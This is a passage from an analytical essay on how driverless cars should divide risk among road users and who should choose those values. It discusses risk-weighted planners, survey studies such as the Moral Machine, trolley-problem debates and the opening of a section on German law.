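The car should drive near the cyclist if the aim is the lowest total risk, and in the middle if the aim is equal risk. If the aim is to protect the worst-off, its position depends on how "worst-off" is defined. The Munich planner minimizes the severity of the worst possible injury, however unlikely that injury is. This rule puts the car near the truck, where it can't reach the cyclist and nobody can suffer an injury worse than 0.4. But the passenger's risk there is the highest in the table, and a rule that protected whoever had the highest *risk* would put the car in the middle.

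Moving from the middle towards the cyclist cuts collisions by 40%, from 15 to 9, but raises the cyclist's risk by 60%. A company that published only its total crash rate would look better for making the change. The argument for encoding designers' values therefore needs its sixth condition, that the gain doesn't come from moving risk onto other people. A cyclist could reasonably object to this change even though the designers haven't made a mistake and their software does exactly what they want.

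### The cost function

Ten times a second, the planner generates many possible paths for the next couple of seconds and estimates every road user's risk on each. It then takes the path with the lowest cost, which normally combines risk, discomfort and lost time. The risk part, as Geisslinger writes it, is

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B ÷ n) J_R

where n is the number of road users and each w is a weight that somebody has to choose.

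- **Total risk (J_B)** is the sum of everyone's risks divided by n. A planner that used only this term would accept a high risk for one person if that lowered the sum.
- **Equality (J_E)** is the average difference between two people's risks. Used alone, it would rather have two people certain to suffer the worst possible injury than give one of them a 10% chance of a slight injury and the other no risk at all.
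- **Protection of the worst-off (J_M)** is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, raised to a power γ. It ignores probability.
- **Responsibility (J_R)** adds up the risks of people who helped to create the danger, each multiplied by a share r between 0 and 1. The minus sign means that their risks count for less.

Harms are much bigger numbers than risks, because a risk includes a tiny probability. Raising the harms to the power γ shrinks them to a similar size, but it also changes how they compare with one another. If γ were 10, for illustration, a harm of 0.8 would count 1,024 times as much as a harm of 0.4. An engineer who adjusts γ to make the terms comparable is therefore also deciding how much worse one injury is than another.

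The responsibility term is the most contentious. If a pedestrian has r = 0.5, the total-risk term counts her risk at half its value. The planner assigns responsibility when a collision would happen somewhere a person couldn't legally have been. It also assigns drivers a small share whatever they do, because their vehicles create most of the danger. Responsibility never reaches 1, so the planner always gives some weight to a person's risk and never favors a plan because it endangers her. But the risk to someone crossing illegally, as Elaine Herzberg was, would still count for less than the risk to a person on a crosswalk.

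Geisslinger and colleagues hope the term will deter people who would step out in front of an AV because they know it will stop. That seems optimistic, since a pedestrian at the kerb doesn't know what r is. They acknowledge that the software can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life.

The planner also has a cap on risk, called the maximum acceptable risk. If any paths stay under the cap, the planner must choose one of them. If none does, it ignores comfort and delay and minimises J_risk alone. Without a cap, a planner that weighs danger against lost time will accept great danger if the delay is long enough. Geisslinger shows this with a car stuck behind a slow scooter on a country road, with trucks coming the other way. The car overtakes without a cap, but stays behind the scooter with a cap of one in ten million. The planner also has to look far enough ahead.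 When it looked only one second ahead instead of two, it couldn't properly assess the risk of overtaking.

### Two thousand simulated drives

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner with equal weights through 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a library of simulated driving problems. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only its own car's risk, and a standard planner, which didn't account for risk. Some scenarios came from recorded traffic, and others were emergencies designed to be hard. The other road users followed fixed scripts, so they never reacted to the car. The crash totals are therefore weak evidence about real roads, and the team couldn't meaningfully test the responsibility term.

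Geisslinger and colleagues compared the 100 highest risks that each planner created for each group. The standard planner created the highest risks for every group. The ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish planner did, but exposed other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. In the simulated crashes, however, the ethical and selfish planners did similar amounts of harm to people outside the car. The team attributes this partly to errors in the risk model and partly to the small number of crashes.

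Geisslinger later repeated the test with weights from a survey: 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst-off. He also tried each term by itself. The table adds up the harm from every crash in the 2,000 scenarios. (The figures for people in other vehicles come from subtracting pedestrians and cyclists from his total for everyone outside the car.)

| Planner | Own car | Pedestrians and cyclists | People in other vehicles | Total |
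|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Survey weights | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |

The survey-weighted planner did 1.91 less harm to pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish planner, but 1.07 more to people in other vehicles and 0.51 more to the AV's own occupants. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from pedestrians and cyclists to the AV, although most of the increase fell on people in other vehicles. Shifting harm to them is harder to defend than shifting it to the AV's passengers, because only the passengers chose to ride in the AV.

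Most of the benefit to pedestrians and cyclists came from counting their risk at all. A planner that minimised total risk did nearly as well for them as the survey-weighted planner, with slightly less harm overall. The equality term makes a difference when it has enough weight. A planner that used only this term caused the least harm to pedestrians and cyclists but considerably more harm in total. The selfish planner caused 23% less total harm than this equality planner, but almost four times as much harm to pedestrians and cyclists. The simulation therefore shows the same pattern as the truck example, with a better total and a worse result for one group.

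The worst-off rule did badly for everyone, including the people it might seem to favour. It ignores probability, so a planner following it will accept many likely injuries to avoid one very unlikely severe injury.

These totals come from few crashes. One person's harm can't exceed 1, so as few as two severe collisions could account for the 1.91. The 0.08 gap between the survey weights and total risk alone may well be due to chance.

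Adding a cap of one in 100,000 to the survey-weighted planner reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, a drop about ten times the difference between that planner and the selfish one. A stricter cap of one in a million reduced it only to 12.73. Geisslinger suspects that slowing down can cause crashes in a simulation where nobody else brakes. The cap hardly changed how the harm was spread between the groups.

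He also found that the selfish and ethical planners' paths looked almost the same in any single scenario. A passenger, or a police officer watching from the pavement, would probably notice nothing unusual about a selfish car. The difference appears only in the combined results of many drives.

### Eighteen experts and one cyclist

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has argued that everyday driving deserves more attention than trolley problems. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) builds on his work and gives the example of a car approaching a crosswalk that it can't see properly. Slowing down protects anyone who might be about to cross but holds up traffic.

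Suryana and colleagues interviewed 18 specialists, 12 from universities and 6 from industry, mostly in the Netherlands, the United States and Britain. They first asked what an AV should consider when it plans a manoeuvre, and sorted the answers into 13 kinds of reasons, including safety, obeying the law, fairness, efficiency, comfort and local custom. One expert pointed out that a car that took no risks might never move.

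The experts then watched a video in which a commuter with an important meeting is riding in an AV that comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Double yellow lines forbid overtaking, and there is no safe passing zone in sight, but the oncoming lane is empty. Only one expert, the sole specialist in AV law, said the car *should* stay behind the cyclist. Several said it should cross the lines, arguing that a car close behind would make the cyclist uncomfortable and that the queue behind the car could create other dangers.

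Suryana and colleagues draw three principles from these answers: safety comes first; the car may bend a traffic rule when obeying it strictly would defeat more important aims; and any such departure needs a justification and should stay within limits.

These are sensible, but "safety first" doesn't settle the case they came from, because one expert cited safety as a reason to follow the cyclist and another as a reason to overtake. The interviewers asked what the car *would* do, so the views on what it *should* do came from experts who volunteered them. Several assumed that a human could take the wheel, which isn't possible in a driverless taxi. The study covered one scenario and 18 people, some from the researchers' own professional networks, so it is better evidence of which considerations matter than of how most experts would rank them.

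A related group has built such reasons into software. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) gives the cyclist, the driver and the policymaker each a satisfaction score from 0 to 1. The car looks for a new path when any score drops below a set threshold. In simulations of a car behind a slower road user, this prompted the car to reconsider paths that no longer fitted one of these people's reasons.

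The scores fall exponentially once the car crosses some limit, and the researchers set the rate at 0.2 for all of them. If the units are metres and seconds, passing a metre too close to the cyclist gives

cyclist's safety score = e^(−0.2 × 1) ≈ 0.82

while five seconds too long behind him gives

driver's score = e^(−0.2 × 5) ≈ 0.37

If both had the same threshold, the driver's impatience would trigger a new plan long before the cyclist's danger did, so designers would need to set different thresholds or rates. The scores usefully make it easy to see whose interest prompted a change of path, but a score of 0.37 for one person isn't necessarily comparable with 0.37 for another.

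### Do drivers' existing duties settle it?

Chris Gerdes, an emeritus professor of engineering at Stanford, thinks designers don't need to weigh one person's risk against another's. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he describes a proposal he developed with Ford. He argues that traffic laws, court decisions and jury instructions already amount to a social contract, under which drivers owe other road users a duty of care. Under the proposal, an AV should obey traffic law unless it has to break it to avoid a collision. If somebody else breaks the rules and creates a danger, the car should do everything physically possible to avoid hitting that person without endangering a third person.

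If a cyclist veers in front of the car, the car is allowed to cross a double yellow line to avoid him only if the oncoming lane is empty. It must not cross when another car is coming, even if a crash with that car would do less harm than hitting the cyclist.

The Munich planner could choose differently. Suppose braking leaves the cyclist with a risk of 0.5, while swerving removes that risk but gives the oncoming driver a risk of 0.2. Minimising total risk means swerving. If the planner discounts the cyclist's risk because he is partly responsible, with r = 0.5, that risk counts as 0.25 and the car still swerves. With r = 0.7, it counts as 0.15, so the car brakes and stays in its lane. Gerdes's rule doesn't use r, so its decision is the same in each case.

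His proposal also lets people who follow the rules trust that an AV won't sacrifice them to save somebody else. The car doesn't have to predict injuries in a fraction of a second, which Gerdes considers practically impossible. The proposal also protects a person who made a mistake more fully than a planner that gives less weight to her risk.

But the duty of care works best when somebody has broken a rule. The truck driver and the cyclist in Geisslinger's picture are both obeying the law, and the car owes care to both of them and to its own passengers. The duty requires the car to leave each a safe distance, but it doesn't determine what to do with the spare half-metre. Gerdes says the duty comes down to a few simple rules, such as keeping a safe following distance and a reasonable and prudent speed, but an engineer still has to turn "safe" and "prudent" into numbers.

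Gerdes's exception for avoiding collisions is also narrow. A Waymo that crosses a double yellow line to get round a parked delivery truck is only avoiding a delay, so the exception doesn't cover it. Gerdes's view is that it should wait, and so should the car behind the cyclist in the expert study. Waymo and several of the experts disagree. His position is easier to check and to defend in court, but he needs to address the delay to the ten drivers queuing behind the Waymo.

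Designers could combine the two approaches by treating the duties as fixed limits, so that the car never swerves into an innocent driver, and using an explicit division of risk to choose among the remaining paths.

### Bad estimates, contested weights and no weights at all

The planner's estimates are much less precise than its formulas suggest. In the truck example, total risk was lowest near the cyclist, assuming eight collisions with him per million passes. If the true number were ten, the total there would be 8.4 and the middle would be better, but no planner can distinguish eight from ten per million by briefly observing a cyclist.

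The Munich model also accounts for only one source of uncertainty, where other road users will go next. It assumes that the car has correctly identified and located them. Uber's software repeatedly classified Herzberg as a vehicle, and a harm model using that classification would have treated her as if a car body protected her. Geisslinger also notes that the model underestimates the chance of a collision because it gives some probability to places off the road where other vehicles can't go. Better predictions would help, and *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) builds on the Munich planner with an improved prediction network.

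Poor estimates of harm are still worth using, because a car without them still has to drive somewhere between the truck and the cyclist. But developers should check for errors that always favour the same group. Errors that affect road users at random partly cancel out over many drives, whereas a model that consistently underestimates the danger to cyclists will put them at more risk on every street.

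The weights have no agreed source either. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately leave them open and say they should come from a social consensus. The later weights are based on a survey of 247 people, who answered nine questions about abstract pairs of risks. Four-fifths of the respondents were men, and most were German. Their answers varied widely, and Geisslinger points out that an average of conflicting views is a compromise that nobody has necessarily agreed to.

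A car driven end to end by one large network may have no such weights, so nobody can look up how it weighs equality. But outsiders could still measure where it positions itself on the road. They could place the software between a simulated truck and a simulated cyclist a few thousand times, vary the speeds and the width of the road, and record how much room it leaves each of them. They could also test the scenarios from Geisslinger's simulations in which his principles led to paths more than ten metres apart after two seconds. If the network consistently favoured its passengers, its developers could change the training examples or the reward and run the same tests again.

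## Who should choose: passengers, the public or designers

The Munich planner needs weights, and its designers think society should choose them. Others would leave such choices to the passenger or the state, and one philosopher would prefer cars to have no setting for them. Most of this dispute concerns rare emergencies in which someone will inevitably be hurt.

### The child in the tunnel

The philosopher Jason Millar describes one such emergency in The Conversation. You are riding in an AV on a single-lane mountain road, about to enter a narrow tunnel, when a child runs out, trips and blocks the entrance. The car can hit and kill the child or swerve into the wall and kill you.

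Millar thinks this problem has no correct answer, so he asks who has the authority to choose an answer. For the passenger, this is an end-of-life decision, and medicine generally leaves those to the person whose life is at stake. A patient with cancer decides whether to have chemotherapy, and her doctors respect her choice within reason. Millar calls it "paternalism by design" when the designers who program the car decide for the passenger.

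The analogy is flawed because a patient who refuses chemotherapy risks her own life, whereas a passenger who tells the car to drive on kills the child. A commenter on Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, suggests a closer comparison, in which two patients need the same organ and the doctors let one of them decide who gets it. Most people would probably keep it for themselves. According to Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, 64% of respondents in a poll that Millar reported said they would sacrifice the child to save themselves.

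Consent therefore supports only half of Millar's proposal. A passenger can agree to let the car hit the wall because she is accepting a risk to herself, but she can't consent on the child's behalf to the car hitting the child.

Roger Crisp, who wrote the blog post, thinks it simpler to suppose that the problem has a right answer we don't know than that it has none. Millar himself rules out some settings, such as a car that swerves only to avoid males. Many people would say a driver did wrong by killing the child, but few would say she did wrong by swerving into the wall. A driver who wants to minimise her chance of acting wrongly should therefore swerve. Crisp thinks the same applies to AVs, other things being equal, except possibly when people step out on purpose to make a car swerve.

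Other commenters object that people approve of the driver who swerves because she gives up her own life freely, whereas a car that swerves takes the life of its passenger, who could be another child. This objection seems right, so Crisp's argument works better for a passenger who chooses to hit the wall than for a designer who makes that choice for her.

Another commenter proposes that the car should drive slowly enough to avoid the problem. Under firm braking (7 m/s²), a car needs about 35 metres to stop from 80 km/h once the brakes take hold, but only about 5 metres from 30 km/h. Somebody chose the car's approach speed long before the child tripped, and that choice probably matters more than any rule about walls.

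### Deciding in advance

Patrick Lin holds designers more responsible than drivers because designers have time to think. In his example, an AV has stopped for children on a crossing when a pickup truck approaches fast from behind. Its designers have programmed it to avoid rear-end collisions, so it turns right, out of the way. The truck continues through the crossing and kills some of the children. If the AV had stayed where it was, its passenger would have suffered whiplash.

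A driver might do the same in a panic, and few people would call her a criminal, but the programmer wrote the rule at a desk, perhaps a year earlier. Lin says the programmer's decision could look like premeditated homicide if she foresaw such deaths, and like gross negligence if she didn't.

"Homicide" seems too strong. A murderer plans and wants a particular death, whereas the programmer wanted fewer injuries and knew at most that a generally useful rule would sometimes go wrong. Governments make similar decisions whenever they set a speed limit above walking pace. But the programmer can't claim to have panicked, and a bad choice is harder to forgive when someone had months to make it.

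Those months also give other people a chance to find the mistake. In another of Lin's examples, a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, and only one is wearing a helmet. A rule that minimises harm would have the car hit the rider with the helmet, because he is more likely to survive. Anyone who reads the rule can see that it punishes people for wearing helmets and may encourage them to stop. Nobody could inspect a driver's reflexes for the same flaw. Engineers could find the mistake with the pickup truck in simulation, and have the car check who is in front of it before it moves.

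But the advantage of planning ahead over reflex depends on designers testing their rules and showing them to people who can object. Uber's engineers chose the one-second braking delay well in advance, but federal investigators examined it only after Elaine Herzberg's death.

### A knob for the passenger

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) develops Millar's idea into a control inside the car. In its simplest form it has three settings. The altruistic one sacrifices the passenger to save other people, the egoistic one does the opposite, and the impartial one minimises the number of deaths.

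Real emergencies involve probabilities, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a knob that turns smoothly from 0 to 1. Its position, x, is the weight on the passenger's life, and 1 − x is the weight on a stranger's. Suppose the passenger sets it at 0.6, swerving has a 50% chance of killing her, and driving on has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian:

swerving = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30

driving on = 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

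The car chooses the option with the lower score, so it swerves. If the pedestrian's chance of dying were 70%, driving on would score 0.28 and the car would drive on. With the knob at the impartial setting of 0.5, the car would still swerve, because swerving would score 0.25 and driving on 0.35.

Higher settings soon become alarming. The car drives on whenever

passenger's risk ÷ pedestrian's risk > (1 − x) ÷ x

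At x = 0.95 the right-hand side is 1/19, so the car would cause a pedestrian's certain death to spare its passenger a 6% chance of death. Contissa and colleagues doubt that such a setting would be legal. They would let each legal system limit how selfish a passenger's setting may be, and they expect insurers to charge passengers more for selfish settings.

Contissa and colleagues argue for the knob mainly on legal grounds. In many countries, the defence of necessity excuses a person who harms someone else to escape a serious danger that she didn't create. A driver heading for the tunnel wall might be able to use this defence, but a programmer probably couldn't, because she was never in danger. They argue that if the passenger chose the setting, the defence may apply again because her own life is at stake.

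The necessity defence probably doesn't cover a passenger who sets her car's ethical knob in her driveway, because it requires a present danger and she isn't in any. Contissa and colleagues answer that she anticipated the danger when she set the knob, but a programmer can anticipate it too. The knob therefore moves the premeditated choice from the programmer to a passenger who has less information and a stronger interest in the result.

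The knob would also be awkward in a robotaxi, whose passengers may be drunk, underage or in disagreement. Pedestrians would have no control over the setting, whoever chose it, a problem that Tesla's speed profiles already raise in everyday driving.

### One setting for everyone

The philosophers Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller think the state should require every car to use the same setting, one that minimises harm to everybody affected. They argue that personal settings create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off if all are selfish than if all cooperate.

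Pan (2022) gives a numerical example in *Autonomous cars*, a summary of their paper. Three people are travelling in two cars, one alone and two together, and each person is equally likely to be in any of the three seats. In an emergency, everyone in one of the cars must die. If both cars minimise deaths, the person travelling alone dies. If both protect their own passengers, each car is equally likely to be lost, so an average of 1.5 people die.

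To see why anyone would choose the selfish setting, take one traveller, Johanna. Suppose that each car is equally likely to be the one that controls the outcome, and that whichever car Johanna is in follows her setting. Her chance of dying in the emergency is then:

| | Everyone else minimises deaths | Everyone else is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna minimises deaths | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Johanna is selfish | 1/6 | 1/2 |

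The 1/6, for instance, is the 1/3 chance that she is alone multiplied by the 1/2 chance that the other car controls the outcome. Johanna is safer with the selfish setting in both columns. But if all three reason as she does, each has a 1/2 chance of dying. A mandatory setting would lower that to 1/3, which none of them could do alone.

The mathematics is sound, but the example assumes that everyone is equally likely to be in any seat. A woman who always drives to work alone would die every time under the mandatory setting, compared with half the time if everyone were selfish, so voting for it would go against her interest. Gogoll and Müller do consider whether their rule would encourage people to share cars. The example also leaves out pedestrians. They have no setting to give up in exchange for other people's restraint, so they depend on whatever rule the car owners or the state choose.

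Bracanović rejects both kinds of setting. In his view, selfish personal settings use strangers merely as a means of keeping the passenger alive. Mandatory settings do the same to whomever the state decides to sacrifice, and also stop people from making their own moral choices. He also argues from consequences, drawing on the philosopher John Harris's thought experiment about a lottery that kills healthy people at random so that each one's organs can save two or more patients. The lottery would save lives, but everyone would live in fear of it. Bracanović expects cars that sacrifice people to have harmful side effects too, and he would give AVs no rules for choosing one life over another.

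It is hard to say how much fear such cars would cause, since people already accept a larger risk of dying in an ordinary car. A bigger difficulty is that a car without such rules still acts in ways its designers can foresee. In the tunnel, it would presumably brake, stay in its lane and hit the child every time. "No ethics setting" is therefore a simple rule to brake regardless of who is in the way. Its advantages are that engineers can test it and it can't discriminate, but it doesn't determine how a car should position itself between a truck and a cyclist.

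### What people approve of and what they would buy

If Gogoll and Müller are right, people will want other people's cars to be impartial and their own to put them first. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found roughly that in six online surveys of 1,928 Americans in 2015. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reproduces their 2016 *Science* paper.

In the first survey, 76% thought it more moral for an AV to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved, and in the second survey only 23% wanted the car to sacrifice its passenger for a single pedestrian, the choice in Millar's tunnel.

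The third survey asked people to imagine riding with someone else, in some cases a member of their own family. They still rated sacrificing the passengers as moral, though by a narrower margin, but were reluctant to buy a car that would do it. On a scale up to 100, the median likelihood of buying was 50 for a car that protected its passengers at all costs and 19 for one that would sacrifice the respondent and a relative riding with them.

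In the fourth, people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. They gave the self-sacrificing car a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but only 33 as a car to buy themselves.

A law is the usual remedy for a problem like this, but respondents didn't want one. In the fifth survey, average support for legally requiring the sacrifice was below the midpoint in every version. In the sixth, people said they would be less likely to buy an AV if the government regulated it that way. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that such a law might lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology.

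A hypothetical example shows how easily that could happen. Suppose a country has 10,000 road deaths a year and AVs would halve them if they did all the driving. Suppose also that in one in 1,000 of the remaining 5,000 deaths, sacrificing a passenger would save a life on balance. The law then saves five people a year. If it deters 1% of travellers from using AVs, 50 more people die each year. It does more harm than good once it deters more than one traveller in 1,000.

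But the surveys may exaggerate how many people it would deter. Respondents had to imagine a fatal choice and then say whether they would buy a car that hardly anyone could buy in 2015. People booking a robotaxi are probably thinking about the price and the wait.

### The Moral Machine

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan next helped create the Moral Machine, a website that put such dilemmas to anyone who visited. It opened in 2016, and visitors made about 40 million choices, in ten languages, from 233 countries and territories. Awad and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 2018 as *The Moral Machine experiment*.

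*SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models simulate human answers, reproduces a typical question. A self-driving car's brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it kills a woman, a boy and a girl on a pedestrian crossing. If it swerves into a concrete barrier, it kills its three passengers: a woman, an elderly man and an elderly woman. The visitor has to choose between the two outcomes.

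Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was completely random, and two tested each of six features of the victims: their number, age, sex, fitness, social status and species (some were pets). The site also varied whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them.

Varying all the features at once lets researchers isolate the effect of each one. To measure the effect of age, they compare how often visitors spared young characters with how often they spared elderly ones, averaging over all other differences between the two groups. The difference between the two rates is called the average marginal component effect. If visitors spared the young 70% of the time and the elderly 30%, the effect of age would be 0.4. It would be zero if visitors ignored age.

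Worldwide, visitors preferred to spare people over pets, more people over fewer and the young over the old. They also tended to spare pedestrians over passengers and people crossing legally over jaywalkers, and they showed a preference for women, fit people and people of higher status.

Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries into three clusters by the similarity of their answers. The first contains North America and much of Europe. The second covers many East Asian and Islamic countries, where the preference for sparing the young was weaker. The third includes Latin America and countries with French influence, where visitors showed a stronger preference for sparing women, the young, the fit and people of high status.

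*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists the site's published scores for four countries:

| Preference for sparing | USA | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| The young | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| People of higher status | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

These scores are relative, with 0 marking the weakest preference among 117 countries and 1 the strongest. Japan's 0.00 means that its visitors had the weakest preference for saving more people, not that they had none. They may well have spared the larger group most of the time.

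### Did the website create the preferences?

The Moral Machine gave people no way to say that two people's lives matter equally. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that this format made people appear to want unequal treatment. They asked people directly how to program AVs, including whether the cars should save children over elderly people, save elderly people over children, or treat them equally. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to seven of the eight questions. The exception was whether to save more people or fewer. In *Machine Morality*, an article in the University of North Carolina magazine Endeavors, Bigman said, "People were much more, in my opinion, reasonable, moral, and nice."

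Cosmos' *How morally egalitarian are we?* presents this as a challenge to the Moral Machine's central claim. Awad and colleagues defend their method by noting that it tested nine features together, which an ordinary survey is too small to do.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Suppose 80% of visitors think sex is irrelevant and ignore it, so that they spare women half the time, while the other 20% always spare women. Then

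share of dilemmas in which women survive = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6

and men survive in the other 0.4. The effect is 0.2 in favour of women, although four people in five want equal treatment. An average can't distinguish this from a mild preference that everyone shares.

Stronger preferences, such as the one for children, need another explanation. Someone may believe, as a matter of policy, that cars should treat all ages alike and still pick the older person when required to choose a victim in a single case on a website. Designers write policy, so Bigman and Gray's question is closer to the one designers face.

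The visitors also chose themselves. They were volunteers with an internet connection and an interest in killer cars, and their number doesn't cure that. With 40 million independent choices, the margin of chance error on a 50% result would be tiny:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 40,000,000) ≈ 0.00008, or 0.008 percentage points

Suppose 70% of visitors were men, but men made up half the population and their answers differed from women's by 10 points. The result would be off by 2 points, about 250 times the chance error. Researchers can reweight the answers by sex or age, but not by whatever made people visit the site.

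A preference isn't justified just because many people share it. Awad and colleagues found that respondents from more unequal countries were more inclined to spare people of high status. Cars that followed local opinion would therefore put poor people in more danger in the countries where they are already most disadvantaged. Bracanović illustrates the general point with abortion and capital punishment, since a referendum can decide whether they are legal but not whether they are right.

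Even people who want to follow public opinion need a way to combine the answers. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) treats 137 countries in the Moral Machine data as voters, each with 24 moral weights that the researchers inferred from its visitors' choices. A small country then counts as much as a large one, which is itself a value choice. And majorities can contradict themselves. Suppose three voters rank three policies, from best to worst:

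- Voter 1: protect passengers, minimise deaths, never swerve
- Voter 2: minimise deaths, never swerve, protect passengers
- Voter 3: never swerve, protect passengers, minimise deaths

Two of the three prefer protecting passengers to minimising deaths, two prefer minimising deaths to never swerving, and two prefer never swerving to protecting passengers. Whichever policy the designer picks, a majority prefers another one.

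### The experiment since 2025

Recent studies have often reused the Moral Machine without repeating it on a representative sample. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) tests language models on 10,000 of its dilemmas and scores each model by its distance from the 2018 human averages. This is a reasonable way to measure how closely a model resembles the human respondents, but a poor way to measure good judgement if those averages partly reflect the forced choice.

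*Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles in the moral machine dilemma*, a 2025 laboratory study, used the original pictures and similar instructions. After each choice, participants saw what the car had supposedly decided, while researchers recorded their brain activity. The instructions were to answer based on "gut instinct". Gut answers suit a study of reactions, but the argument for AVs was that designers can do better than a gut reaction because they have time to think, and a company that encoded these answers would give up that advantage.

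Dong, You and Li (2025), in *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, ran two experiments, with 254 and 269 participants, one about sacrificing a pedestrian and the other about sacrificing the driver. In both, people preferred to leave the decision to a human driver rather than to AI. The Moral Machine didn't include that option, and it isn't possible in a driverless taxi. The only people who could decide are those who program the taxi, regulate it or ride in it, and they would have to decide beforehand.

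### Are trolley cases any use?

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, replies to four versions of the objection that the surveys and philosophy about such dilemmas might be a waste of time if real cars never face them.

One objection to trolley cases is that they won't happen. Himmelreich argues that a car moving slowly enough to control whom it hits can usually avoid hitting anyone, while a car moving too fast to avoid a collision lacks that control. Keeling grants this for the sake of argument and compares trolley cases to the ideal gas law, which helps to explain how real gases behave even though no gas is ideal. An artificial case can likewise reveal what matters morally by removing everything else.

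Keeling gives an example in which a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. The AV can brake, in which case the skid kills the pedestrians, or it can accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him but saving the pedestrians. If only the amount of harm mattered, the AV would have to hit him. Keeling thinks braking is clearly permissible, so something else must count too, perhaps the difference between killing people and letting them die. The example is a useful test for the planners that engineers write. A planner that minimised only total risk, like one of those Geisslinger simulated, would presumably hit the motorcyclist if it could predict the skid.

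The second complaint is that trolley cases involve certain deaths, while real driving involves risks. Keeling answers that a car weighing risks needs probabilities, but somebody still has to decide how good or bad each outcome is, and trolley cases help with that.

They help less than Keeling suggests, though. The motorcyclist case may show that killing is worse than letting die, but not how much worse, and a cost function needs a number. Someone who is sure that a cyclist's life matters more than a passenger's time still has to choose w.

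The third complaint is that modern driving software learns from examples and doesn't follow explicit moral rules. Keeling accepts this as a decisive objection to algorithms that take a trolley case as input and output a victim, because a real car won't have information about who would survive. He wants philosophers to work out what makes an action right, and engineers and other stakeholders to turn that into software through a design process. A team training a network could use the motorcyclist case as a test without writing a rule about him.

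Himmelreich's last complaint is that trolley cases are about what one person should do, whereas society as a whole has to agree on a policy. Keeling accepts that the public must be broadly willing to live with a car's values, but he denies that this is enough, because a society could agree on something immoral. Keeling's argument is stronger, although it leaves open who gets to declare that society is wrong.

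### What a survey can tell a designer

Bonnefon and colleagues hoped their 2016 paper would begin a collective discussion about the algorithms people would accept. Surveys are good at measuring acceptance. A company can use them to find out whether customers will refuse a car or pedestrians will resent it. They can also show where people still agree when the question changes. Saving more lives was popular both on the Moral Machine and in Bigman and Gray's questions, but preferences based on sex or status were not popular once people could choose to treat everyone equally, and German law now forbids cars to weigh such traits. Designers therefore have fairly good evidence that the public would accept a car that saves the most people regardless of who they are.

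Some scholars want more than advice from the public. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reviews a book in which Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair insist that "we the people" must decide whom cars save. Others would combine ordinary people's intuitions with expert judgement, a method that *Goodness behind a wheel* calls "hybrid". This seems more promising, because experts can spot that a popular rule punishes people for wearing helmets, and the public can object when experts undervalue something.

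It is sensible to divide authority according to who bears the risk. Passengers can choose anything that endangers only themselves, including having the car hit a tunnel wall to avoid someone else. Legislators should set the limits on what a car may do to other people, since those people have no other say. Designers will still choose most of the numerical settings within those limits, so they should have to publish and defend their choices.

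Surveys would help more if they asked about those numbers. Krügel and Uhl (2022) made a start in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* with an interactive display of traffic situations, which covers how cars divide risk in regular traffic as well as whose life to save in a crash. A commenter on Crisp's post suggested another question: if manufacturers discovered that driving at 80% of the speed limit would prevent nearly all collisions with pedestrians and cyclists but make journeys 25% longer, should owners be able to switch that off? The commenter expects that most owners would switch it off. Researchers should also ask pedestrians and cyclists.

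## German and British law on how a driverless car must drive

Germany and Britain have passed laws that limit what a driverless car may do to other people. The German law specifies how a car must act in certain conflicts and requires a human to approve manoeuvres that would break a traffic rule. The British law sets a general standard based on careful and competent human drivers, and requires the government to publish principles for applying it. Designers still choose most of the numerical values under both laws.

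### Germany's 20 rules

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed 14 people to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional court judge, chaired the group, which included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, an auxiliary bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) produced 20 non-binding rules.

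Under the second rule, the state should license automated driving only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving, which the commission calls a positive balance of risks. The benchmark is human driving in general, not a careful driver.

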